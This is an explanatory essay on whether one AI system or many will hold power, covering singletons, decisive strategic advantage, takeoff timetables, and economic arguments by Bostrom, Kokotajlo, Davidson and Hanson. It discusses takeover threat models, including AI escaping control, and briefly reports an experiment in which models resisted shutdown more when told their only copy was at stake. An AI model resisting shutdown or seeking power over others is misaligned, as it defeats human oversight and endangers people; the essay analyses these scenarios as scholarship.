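# One Dominant AI System or Many in Balance

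## What it would mean for one AI system to dominate

Companies and governments now use AI systems to write software, run errands online and do research, often in the same markets and institutions. As these systems grow more powerful, one might come to control what the others can do, or many might coexist without any one dominating. Philosophers, economists and scholars of international relations disagree about which is more likely. They borrow their terms from the study of states, where a world with one centre of power is unipolar and a world with several is multipolar.

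In the AI debate, a unipolar outcome is one in which a single AI system, or a single actor using it, can impose its will on all others. In a multipolar outcome, several systems or actors hold power and none can impose its will on the rest. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the term "polarity problem" for the question of how probable a unipolar outcome is, given that at least one strategic, power-seeking general AI exists. This condition excludes worlds in which capable AI systems seek no power for themselves, though such a world could still become unipolar if a person or government used one of those systems to dominate everyone else.

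In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. An AI, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could be a singleton. Bostrom also allowed for a moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself, provided that it coordinated behaviour at the level of world society. A singleton could contain a great variety of agents with goals of their own, as a liberal state does.

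A singleton and a unipolar outcome can occur together, but either can occur without the other. The universal moral code would be a singleton with no dominant party. A system that could overpower everyone this year, but could not stop a challenger from arising next year, would have produced a unipolar outcome but not a singleton. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states. His forecast concerns the very long run, gives no date, and does not depend on AI in particular.

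The other term, "decisive strategic advantage", concerns the means of domination. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used it for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to make complete world domination possible, though the holder might never use it. The advantage is relative to the opposition. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. An AI could do terrible damage without a decisive advantage, so Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, proposed a weaker notion, the "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. For example, an AI that struck too early and killed hundreds of millions of people before it lost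 would have had a major advantage but not a decisive one.

### What counts as one system

It is not obvious what counts as one AI system. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household in 2030 whose owner lets an assistant program speed up the internet connection. The program starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model. A cluster of small open-source agents probes the router, and an agent that nobody can later trace authorises a route through a defence contractor's network. The assistant and its copies might be eighteen agents or one, and the other company's model might be a separate agent or, for the length of the job, part of the same one.

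Four levels matter in questions of power. The lowest is the running copy, a single process working on a single task. Next is the model, the trained file of numbers, called weights, from which any number of copies can run. Above the model is the developer, the company that can retrain it or switch it off, and above the developer is the state, which can tax, regulate or seize the company.

Whether one AI system dominates can depend on the level at which we count systems, such as copies or models. Suppose that a million copies of one model do 70% of an economy's paid work, split equally. Each copy does only 0.00007% of the work, so none of them looks powerful unless we count them together as one model, which supplies the full 70%. A million copies is plausible because copying is so cheap. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, another essay by Bostrom, says that an extra copy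 costs almost nothing apart from the hardware, though it adds that using the hardware for one large intellect might be more efficient.

The million copies amount to one power only if they work together. *Paths to singleton*, an outline of how AI might come to hold power, assumes that agents with the same goals will coordinate well enough to count as one. That assumption can fail. Arbel and colleagues point to indexical goals, which an agent regards as met only if it meets them itself. For example, someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it. Copies of a model with such goals would be rivals despite having identical weights.

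There is little evidence on how current models treat their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by the research group Palisade Research, in which models that already resisted being shut down did so more often when the researchers told them in the prompt that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a hint that some models extend a kind of self-concern to their copies. That may be right, but the same prompt also included a statement that the models would never run again, and this blunter wording about shutdown might have had the same effect without any concern for copies.

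Philosophers of mind draw even finer distinctions. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers the model, the hardware that runs it, the model as it runs in one conversation, and the thread of a conversation that passes from one model to another. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports a list of six framings of an AI self, including the collective, the lineage and the character. These writers are looking for a mind or a self, while the cruder question about power is whether the parts act as one when somebody opposes them. By that standard, the United States is one actor in a war, even though its roughly 330 million people disagree about many things.

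Dominance at one of the upper levels also need not mean dominance at another. The discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an instalment of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, used the atomic bomb as a test case. Grace thought it plausible that the United States could have used its early monopoly to dominate the world, but noted that any small group inside the project would have found this hard. Another participant doubted that the United States could have done it, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Much recent writing assigns the decisive advantage to states. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe a "dominance doctrine", on which the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI could easily neutralise its opponents. They note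 that this doctrine assumes the builders stay in charge of what they built. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, do not make that assumption. They write that a state with such an advantage could turn the anarchy of international relations into a hierarchy, but that an AI that escaped control might itself stand at the top.

### Three tests of dominance

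People who call a system dominant may be using any of three tests: how much of the world's computing, money or output it controls (the share test), whether it can stop others from doing what they want (the blocking test), or whether it would prevail if all others opposed it at once (the opposition test). In the opposition test, "all others" includes people, firms and governments as well as rival AI systems. Only a system that passes this test has produced a unipolar outcome.

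A small example shows how much the tests differ. Suppose five systems divide the world's computing capacity, with A holding 40% and B, C, D and E holding 15% each. Suppose also that the side with more capacity wins any contest, and that a common project, such as a shared technical standard, needs the support of systems that hold two thirds of all capacity.

| Test | What happens | Does A pass? |
|---|---|---|
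| Share | A has more than two and a half times the capacity of any rival | Yes |
| Blocking | Without A, the others muster 60%, short of two thirds | Yes |
| Opposition | A beats any two rivals (40 to 30), loses to any three (40 to 45) and loses to all four (40 to 60) | No |

Although A is by far the largest system and holds a veto, it cannot impose anything on the rest if they combine. Two systems can hold vetoes at the same time, for example if A and B had 40% each, but at most one can pass the opposition test.

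A 51% share is enough for A only if capacity alone decides a contest. Suppose A has 60% of the computing, but each unit held by the others counts double because they also command police and armies. A then loses by 60 to 80. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made a similar objection in the discussion under Grace's post. He thought an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to lose many of its assets to force than to begin taking the world's resources without serious repercussions. He also thought the arithmetic was discouraging for a small project. If a team with a budget of a billion dollars multiplied its output by 10,000, it would produce ten trillion dollars, which he called a modest fraction of total output; a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He made an exception for a rapid and unexpected jump in capability, and much of the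 later argument is about how likely such a jump is.

A system might also fail the share test and pass the opposition test. The participant Christiano was answering had argued that a project need not capture half of the world economy if it captured the right part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Cortés and Pizarro, also discussed in that thread, overthrew empires of millions with a few hundred men each. These conquests are weaker examples of dominance by a tiny party than they seem, because disease helped the Spaniards and local rebels joined them in large numbers, so they never faced all the others together. But they were able to keep the others from combining, which in practice may be just as good as being able to defeat them all at once.

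### Two senses of equilibrium

People who expect many AI systems to persist often say the systems will reach an equilibrium, but "equilibrium" has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

In game theory, an equilibrium is a state in which no participant gains by changing its behaviour alone. For example, suppose two equally strong AI systems can each either trade or arm for conflict. If both trade, each gets 3. If one arms while the other trades, the armed system gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both arm, each gets 1. Both arming is an equilibrium, because a system that disarmed alone would drop from 1 to 0. Both trading is not, because either system could go from 3 to 4 by arming. An equilibrium can therefore be worse for every participant than another possible outcome. *Paths to singleton* describes a situation with this structure, in which a group would do best by trading but the first member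 to retool for conflict gains a substantial advantage.

An equilibrium is stable if a system returns to it after a small disturbance. Suppose two developers each hold half of the world's AI capability, and a discovery moves one of them to 52%, opening a gap of four percentage points. If the other developer can copy fast enough to halve the gap every year, the gap shrinks to two points, then to one, and the balance is gradually restored. If the head start speeds up the leader's research so that the gap doubles every year, the gap grows to 8, 16, 32 and then 64 points, and after four years the leader holds 82%.

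A balance can be stable in the game-theoretic sense without being self-restoring. In the doubling case, both developers may already be spending all they can on research, so neither would gain by changing course alone, yet one lucky discovery ends the balance for good. *Paths to singleton* describes humanity's present situation as "a potentially unstable multipolar arrangement", and the doubt there is about self-restoring stability. The same outline treats a singleton, once established, as always stable, on the grounds that it would have both the incentive and the ability to suppress rivals, whereas Bostrom said only that a singleton "might be" stable.

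### Systems, firms, users and governments as a network

Some of the arguments treat the parties as a network, because ownership alone doesn't show who depends on whom. Each AI system, firm, user or government is a node, and a link joins two nodes when one affects the other. For example, a firm supplies chips, a user follows advice, a regulator grants a licence, or one system reads another's output and acts on it. Each link has a direction and a strength. A system may shape the decisions of ten million users while no single user noticeably affects the system.

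In the household that Arbel and colleagues imagine, the open-source agents were the smallest and least capable programs. But they consulted an outside mapping service and fed data back to the larger models, which used it to draw up their proposals. This position in the network gave them more influence than their size would suggest. Drawing the network again raises the question of levels, because the assistant and its copies could be shown as eighteen nodes or one, and a single node would hide any disagreement among the copies.

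The usual ways of measuring AI are a poor guide to whether one system dominates, because they don't measure the connections between systems. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) observes that benchmarks, for all their differences, measure the performance of single models, and that most people in the field mainly picture its future as a single superintelligent agent.

### How the dispute took shape

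In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, but left open whether other machines would match it.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated that gap in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a single project could improve itself from a small start to overwhelming power, while Hanson expected the gains to be spread over many parties. Bostrom's 2014 book brought the question to a wider public and said the answer depends on how quickly the leading project advances compared with the gap to its nearest competitor. The book devotes much more space to a single winner than to many. *Superintelligence 17*, a later instalment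 of the same reading group, warns against taking that emphasis as the field's consensus, and names Hanson as perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that multipolar outcomes are more likely.

Three views have emerged. In the first, a single system pulls ahead until even a coalition of the others cannot resist it. In the second, many systems stay in balance because advances spread and the others remain strong enough to check any leader. In the third, many systems persist and none dominates, but no human or machine controls the overall direction.

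People who hold these views disagree on five open questions. The first is whether a lead in AI research grows, as AI speeds up the work that produces better AI, or shrinks through copying, trade, staff moves and theft. The second is whether the leader could use its lead to control others. The third is whether the others would unite against a leader or come to terms with it one at a time. The fourth is whether users and firms will concentrate on one system or use many. The fifth is which agents influence the rest when large numbers of them interact.

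## The case that one system pulls ahead

Two arguments support the prediction that one system will come to dominate. The first is that once AI does most of the work of improving AI, a project with a modest head start could end up with a system far more capable than any rival's. The second is that if growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, the largest economy could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone.

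### A six-month head start

Bostrom made the capability argument in the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*. It depends on the length of the "takeoff", the period in which AI rises from human level to far above it. If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before another begins. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it together, and none may ever be far enough ahead to dominate. A takeoff of about a year is harder to judge, but Bostrom used a worked example to show that it could still produce a single winner.

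Bostrom divided the takeoff at a point he called the crossover. *Superintelligence 6* (2014), from Grace's reading group, defines this as the level at which most of the inputs to an AI's further improvement come from the AI itself. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover, and three more to reach strong superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as beyond the abilities of human civilisation as a whole. Suppose also that one project starts six months before the next.

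| Month | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts from human level | Not yet there |
| 6 | Three months short of the crossover | Starts from human level |
| 9 | Reaches the crossover | Six months short of the crossover |
| 12 | Reaches strong superintelligence | Three months short of the crossover |
| 15 | | Reaches the crossover |
| 18 | | Reaches strong superintelligence |

Although the two takeoffs overlap for six months, the leader finishes three months before the follower's AI begins to drive its own progress. Bostrom concluded that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage and could use it to disable its competitors.

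The leader finishes before the follower reaches the crossover if its lead is longer than the final three months of faster progress. With a lead of L months, the follower reaches the crossover in month L + 9, while the leader finishes in month 12, so L has to be more than three. The nine months of slower progress make no difference, because both projects have to go through them.

Bostrom looked at six Cold War technologies to see how long leads usually are. The second superpower trailed the first by about 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for launching a satellite, 1 for launching a person into space, 4 for the intercontinental missile and 60 for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Five of the six leads are longer than a three-month sprint, but only three are longer than a two-year one. These projects needed factories and test sites, and Bostrom thought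 large software projects might be a closer parallel to AI. However, he found it hard to give typical lags for software because companies release it in stages and rival products do different things.

In the example, the follower learns nothing from the leader. Bostrom knew that imitation usually helps followers, but he thought a project could fall too far behind to use the leader's discoveries, perhaps because they run only on a more advanced platform. An AI might also keep secrets better than a company does, since its parts need not have interests of their own and it has no unhappy employees for a competitor to hire away.

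Bostrom also thought that an AI would be more likely than a human government to use a decisive advantage. Most people would not stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and few states would risk all their territory for a small chance of a much larger one. But an AI might value each additional unit of resources as much as the last, which could make a gamble for control of the world attractive. This depends on the AI's goals, which cannot be inferred from the timetable.

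### Why progress might run away

Bostrom's timetable requires far more progress in the last three months than in the first nine. Yudkowsky defended the idea of such a burst in his 2008 debate with Hanson. He argued that evolution produced the human brain, and people used it to invent everything from ploughs to computers, but they could not use these inventions to redesign the brain itself very much. An AI that can rewrite its own program is different, because each improvement can make it better at finding the next.

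A simple calculation shows why Yudkowsky expected an extreme outcome. Suppose each improvement makes 0.9 further improvements possible on average. The first leads to 0.9 more, those lead to 0.81, and the whole series adds up to only ten. If each improvement instead makes 1.1 others possible, every round is larger than the one before, and the fiftieth round after the first brings about 117 improvements. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to the chain reaction in a pile of uranium, which dies out below a critical point and runs away above it. He thought growth would stay at a pace people could follow only if returns diminished at almost exactly the right rate.

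He also thought that people would misjudge how far such a process had to go. As Bostrom reports his view, we get our ideas of "smart" and "stupid" from comparing humans with one another, but the differences among humans are trivial compared with the gap between any human and a superintelligence. An AI could therefore seem rather dim and then appear to jump suddenly past everyone, even if its progress had been steady.

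The chain-reaction argument explains how progress could run away, but it doesn't show that each improvement in AI research leads to more than one other, as a runaway requires. If good ideas get harder to find as a field matures, each improvement might lead to 1.1 others at first and 0.9 later, and the explosion would stop partway. The gap between the leading system and the others would depend on when it stopped.

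The idea now has supporters in the AI industry. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive because it might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. They also quote a pitch deck in which the AI company Anthropic predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. Anthropic had an obvious reason to tell investors this, so the deck is better evidence that the idea has spread than that it is true.

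### Kokotajlo's argument for a slow takeoff

Many people who doubt that one project will win also doubt that progress will come in a sudden burst. They expect continuous growth spread over many parties, more like the Industrial Revolution. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo took as his premise Christiano's description of the future as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that even in this world there was at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would be able to gain a decisive advantage.

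Kokotajlo began with war, imagining ratings for the fighting power of states like the Elo ratings of chess players, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that the Axis powers of 1941 were about 300 points weaker than the rest of the world combined, but that the Germany of 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. He thought 30 years could make such a difference because, in naval history, a single ship of a new type could sometimes defeat a whole fleet of the old type. He concluded that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier.

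The comparison is rough. Kokotajlo said he was no historian, and a German army sent back to 1910 would soon have needed fuel and spare parts that nobody produced enough of at the time. But wars between unequal armies sometimes end quickly. Aschenbrenner's essay *The Free World Must Prevail* gives the example of the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying over 3,000. He suggests that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

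Kokotajlo reasoned that if technology moves 10 times faster, a three-year lead should give as much advantage as a 30-year lead did before. If it moves 100 times faster, 0.3 years (less than four months) should be enough. He thought leads of that length were fairly common among technology companies.

Kokotajlo argued that the leader could keep its lead even if, as critics usually object, no single project can out-invent the rest of the world. Suppose that everyone can use 1,000 public ideas, that the leader has 100 secret ones, and that each of ten rivals has 50. The rivals hold 500 secrets between them, but none can use another's, so each works with 1,050 ideas while the leader works with 1,100. If having more ideas makes it easier to find new ones, the leader's stock will also grow fastest, although the rivals together discover much more.

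He expected secrets to last long enough for this to matter, because leaks and spying depend on people and would not speed up 10 to 100 times along with the technology. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. A project also would not have to sell its discoveries at once to survive. DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, for example, was then losing about a billion dollars a year and had never made a profit.

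In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies stop publishing but keep using what everyone else publishes. The front-runner starts a year ahead, and leaks and sales cut its lead to six months, which he compared to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution. But if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. His figures would require progress to be 30 to 300 times as fast.

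### The mistake in the argument

This slip matters less than an error that Kokotajlo himself found. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had made a "big mistake". He had confused two measures of a project's lead, the number of ideas it has that its rivals lack and the time its rivals would need to catch up.

Suppose that a follower gains 10 ideas a year today and will gain 100 a year once AI has sped up research.

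| Size of the lead in ideas | Time to catch up at 10 ideas a year | Time to catch up at 100 ideas a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 years | 0.3 years |
| 300 | 30 years | 3 years |

If conquering the world takes a 300-idea lead, then a three-year lead is enough at the faster pace of research, as Kokotajlo had argued in 2019. But a company three years ahead today leads by only 30 ideas. When research speeds up, that lead shrinks to less than four months, even if the company never leaks an idea. To stay three years ahead, it must accumulate ten times as many secret ideas. Kokotajlo concluded that this would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

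How fast the leader's lead in time shrinks depends on where its progress comes from. Kokotajlo compared two projects that rely entirely on their own discoveries to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. He then supposed that 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which he compared to a strong wind pushing both cars. In that case the lead in distance still grows slightly, but the lead in time shrinks greatly.

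The correction weakens Bostrom's example much less. In that example, each project advances on its own and a six-month lead stays six months. This simplification is reasonable after the crossover, when by definition most of a project's progress comes from its own AI. It is less reasonable before then. Grace noted that most of a project's improvement in that period comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A project therefore has to maintain a lead of several months through that period while public progress erodes it.

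Kokotajlo told one reader that the corrected argument led to something close to the opposite conclusion, at least where many parties share in the progress. He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a slow takeoff, and that such leads were common at the start. He also suggested that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for one company. The review includes no calculation for the 30%, so it is best read as a guess about how concentrated research must be before publicly shared progress stops mattering.

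By then Kokotajlo and Christiano disagreed less than they had seemed to. Christiano accepted that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not need to fight the United States government if it could gain control of it through lobbying, activism and some underhand methods. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything. That would be a unipolar outcome only if the ten acted as a single agent.

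### Outgrowing the world

A leader might also dominate by outgrowing its rivals. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, considers whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. He calls the essay speculative and sets aside the possibility of other countries intervening by force.

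In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative size never changes. If one starts at 2 and the other at 1, they reach 4 and 2 after 30 years, then 8 and 4 after 60.

Davidson argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do both mental and physical work, could change this pattern. An economy today cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With AGI, it could build more computers and robots, which would produce more output to spend on building still more of them. The growth rate itself might then rise as the economy expanded. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth this much.

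He illustrates the idea with a formula for an economy's output at time t:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the starting size and k is a constant that sets the speed of growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times the current size, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. With k = 0.01, economies that start at 2 and 1 grow as follows.

| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Larger economy's share |
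|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 98% |

Most of the change in the ratio comes at the end. It takes 40 units of time to go from 2 to 6, and only nine more to reach 51. At t = 50 the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, which is impossible, so the model must break down before then. Davidson's argument depends only on the weaker claim that growth becomes fast enough for output to double every couple of years. He thinks that at the limits of technology, both mental labour and physical infrastructure could double in weeks.

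The formula has the same structure as Bostrom's timetable. The smaller economy reaches size 2 at t = 50, so it follows the larger one's path exactly 50 units behind. It falls too far behind in size to catch up because the larger economy's explosion arrives before those 50 units have passed. In both models, a constant time lead becomes decisive if it is longer than the time left before the fastest growth.

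### Trade and supply chains

The formula ignores trade between countries. An economy that buys freely from others can draw on their growth as well as its own, so the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc. Davidson points out that the United States produces about 25% of world output. If the countries producing the other 75% traded together and excluded the United States, they would outgrow it. In the formula, with starting sizes of 1 and 3 and the same k, the American share would fall from 25% to less than 5% by t = 30.

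His reply is that the same argument could favor a leader with more than half of world output, which could exclude the others. He finds it plausible that AI could give the United States that much. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The estimate is about right if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American to foreign output, since a 25% share cannot itself rise eightfold. The ratio would go from 25:75 to 200:75, giving the United States 73%. However, Britain began with a small share, and a country that already produces a quarter of world output may not be able to match its rise.

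The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. They could form a bloc that outgrew everyone else, but the outcome would be unipolar only if the bloc acted as a single power. Davidson's fourth objection is about whether the members could trust one another not to form a smaller bloc later.

A country may also be unable to stop trading, because no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips go through many essential steps in different countries, and the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chip-making machines before it could make more chips alone. Davidson accepts that a sudden break would be expensive, and imagines it might cut every country's output to a third. But a leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half, and if output soon doubled every year or even every week, the loss would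 not last long. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw in order to negotiate terms that preserved its advantage.

This reply works only if the break hurts both sides about equally. Suppose the leader has 60 and the rest of the world has 40. If both fall to a third of their starting level, the leader has 20 against 13.3 and still holds 60%. If the leader falls to 20 while the others fall only to 25, it holds 44% and has lost the majority the plan depends on. Which result is more likely depends on who owns the parts of the supply chain that are hardest to replace. In the ASML example, that owner is outside the United States.

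### Copying

Davidson considers the spread of technology the most serious objection. Countries behind the frontier can copy discoveries that the leader had to make. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. In AI, he says, OpenAI made systems like its o1 model much easier to reproduce when it announced the model with a graph of how performance rose with the computing used to answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. If a leader sells access to its AI, customers can train their own systems on the outputs, and if it sells robots, it cannot stop buyers from taking them apart.

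A government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to block many of these sales, against the wishes of companies competing to make them. Davidson thinks the pressure to sell would be very strong, because AI would be most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, most of which are outside the United States. American AI might, for example, direct German workers in German factories as they built the first advanced robots. Those robots would be in Germany, and so would the next generation they built. American companies might keep much of the profit, especially if one of them had a monopoly, but the physical economy would grow in many countries at once.

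Copying might still be too slow for other countries to catch up. If invention became 100 times faster while foreign engineers worked at their usual speed, the products they were learning to imitate would be obsolete before they finished. But if those engineers could use AI nearly as good as the leader's, copying might speed up along with invention. Whether other countries can keep up therefore depends a lot on whether the leader sells its best AI abroad.

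Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it had more than half of world output, accepted a short-term loss, was well coordinated and made a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doubts that the United States would do this in its present form, since shutting out other democracies would make everyone poorer and conflict with values that many Americans hold. He thinks it might still happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to run the government and the economy, or if the United States and its allies extended their existing controls on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. He is unsure whether copying would keep the United States, or a bloc that it led, from exceeding 90% of world output.

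### Resources in space

Even a country that outgrew everyone might not stay ahead. Once it reached the limits of what technology can do, its growth would slow and the others could catch up. Davidson argues that the leading country could prevent this by taking resources that nobody yet owns, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have an advantage that others could not remove by copying its technology.

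Suppose a country is far ahead in technology and produces 90% of world output when it becomes practical to collect energy throughout the solar system. If every country takes resources in proportion to its output, the leader takes 90%. When the others later match its technology, it still has nine times as much energy as all of them combined. The expansion has made a temporary lead permanent without increasing the leader's share.

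Space could preserve a country's existing dominance, but it could create dominance only if the race for resources favoured the leader out of proportion to its size, so that a country with 60% of output could take more than 90% of the solar system. Davidson finds this plausible but leaves the question open. The other countries would have strong reasons to resist if they saw they were about to become powerless, although the leader might be able to credibly promise to respect their sovereignty.

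### A single company

In an appendix, Davidson asks whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world, including its own country. The company would first gain a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might do this by automating AI research before its rivals, then using its lead to buy most of the world's AI computing power, lobby for favourable rules or sabotage those rivals. It would then control nearly all of the world's mental labour, counting AI labour and adjusting for quality.

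That would not be enough to produce more than half of world output, because mental labour needs machines, buildings and other physical capital. Davidson puts the world's stock of this capital at about $400 trillion, far more than any company could buy. The company would have to start with a small amount and use it to build more before its monopoly ended. If it acquired $1 trillion of capital with nine months left and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion by the end.

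This case depends on how fast physical capital doubles. Davidson originally expected it to double about once a year after AGI, and said he would bet against doubling as fast as once a month. At one doubling a year, $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months, and would take more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion even if nobody else built anything.

He later added a note saying that he now found the plan more plausible. He now thinks the right starting point for the imagined company is the AI that would exist just after a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* describes this as a period in which software improvements alone make AI progress faster and faster, even with fixed hardware. AI developed through such a period might design machines that reproduce much faster than anything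 AGI could build at first.

A company has one advantage over a country: its managers can refuse any sale that would help a competitor catch up. But for months or years, it would also have to keep its own government from stepping in while it built up industrial power it could turn to military use. Davidson considers success unlikely but "surprisingly plausible".

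## The case that many systems stay in balance

Davidson's imagined company could refuse any sale that might help a competitor. People who expect a multipolar outcome think this would usually weaken the company by cutting it off from what everyone else knows and makes. They also argue that very capable AI may consist of many limited systems working together, so there would be no single system to pull ahead. Some add that a world with several powers would be safer, which is a reason to want this outcome but not evidence that it will happen.

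### Many small improvements

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011, this time live, over whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry did of theirs. Hanson wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) that the answer depends on how much a single undiscovered insight into the design of minds could achieve. A powerful enough insight could start the chain reaction Yudkowsky described, because the AI built on it might find the next insight before all the other teams combined could.

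Hanson thought that powerful insights were rare. Research on innovation finds that most value comes from many small improvements, and that broad improvements usually depend on many small ones. Intelligence is an extremely broad target, since it covers nearly every mental task. Older AI researchers commonly said that new designs were rearrangements of earlier ones, and most successes in the field came when cheaper hardware let people run old methods with more computing power. Hanson compared one project inventing superintelligence to a medieval blacksmith forging all of industry in his shop and then using it to rule the town.

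Suppose 1,000 firms each make one improvement a year, and each improvement raises the productivity of anyone who uses it by 0.02%. If the firms sell their improvements to one another, each firm benefits from all 1,000 and grows by about 22% a year. A project that is ten times as inventive as the average firm, but neither buys nor sells improvements, has only its own ten and grows by 0.2%. It would have to be 1,000 times as inventive as the average firm to keep up.

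The leading companies Kokotajlo describes avoid this penalty by using public research while keeping their own discoveries secret. In the example, a project that did this would have 1,010 improvements a year while everyone else had 1,000, and after ten years it would be about 2% ahead. But if one insight made the project 10,000 times as inventive as an average firm, it would make ten times as many improvements as all the others combined. Its productivity would rise more than sevenfold in a year, even without trade.

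*Two draft papers*, a 2006 post to the extropy-chat mailing list, states that when knowledge builds up in many small, compatible pieces, growth happens in the largest system that can share them. Genes, for example, spread mainly within a species, so the improvements that arise in one family are usually small compared with those it gets from the rest of the species. A firm that trades is in a similar position within its economy.

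Yudkowsky's counterexample was that humans completely dominate chimpanzees. Hanson replied that the decisive human advantage was culture, which let people accumulate what others had learned, and that chimpanzees could neither copy it nor usefully work alongside those who had it. In the farming and industrial revolutions, by contrast, those who came second still gained a lot. The argument for balance therefore requires that rivals can copy the leader or trade with it. If advanced AI left them unable to do either, they would be in the chimpanzees' position, and having more of them would not help.

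*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical response to Hanson's views, quotes his forecast that sometime in the next few centuries the world economy may start doubling every few months or faster. But he expects the whole economy to speed up together, because each innovation is tiny compared with the total.

Hanson's record since 2011 is mixed. He was right that computing power would matter more than clever new designs. But he also took seriously CYC, a project to build a huge computer store of knowledge, and expected broad ability to come from many separate contributions. Instead, language models with one fairly simple design learned to translate, write software and answer questions from the same training. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks very hard to defend. He also cited evidence that no academic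 field is "lumpy" when progress is measured by citations, but citations measure the attention a paper received and may not reflect how much it improved a system. And if progress depends mostly on computing power, no team can win with a brilliant idea alone, but the team that can afford the most computers might still pull ahead.

### Services instead of a single mind

Hanson's argument is about where improvements come from. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a related argument about the AI systems themselves. He objected that researchers studying superintelligence usually picture a single mind pursuing its goals, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He proposed thinking of AI as a growing collection of services, each performing a limited task, and called the end point "comprehensive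 AI services".

In his talk *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI systems come from research and development, which is itself "a bunch of tasks to automate". Automating these tasks speeds up the development of new systems, including systems that do research. Eventually people can get a service for any task, because they can ask for one to be developed if none exists. The general intelligence lies in this ability to produce services, and no single service needs to have it.

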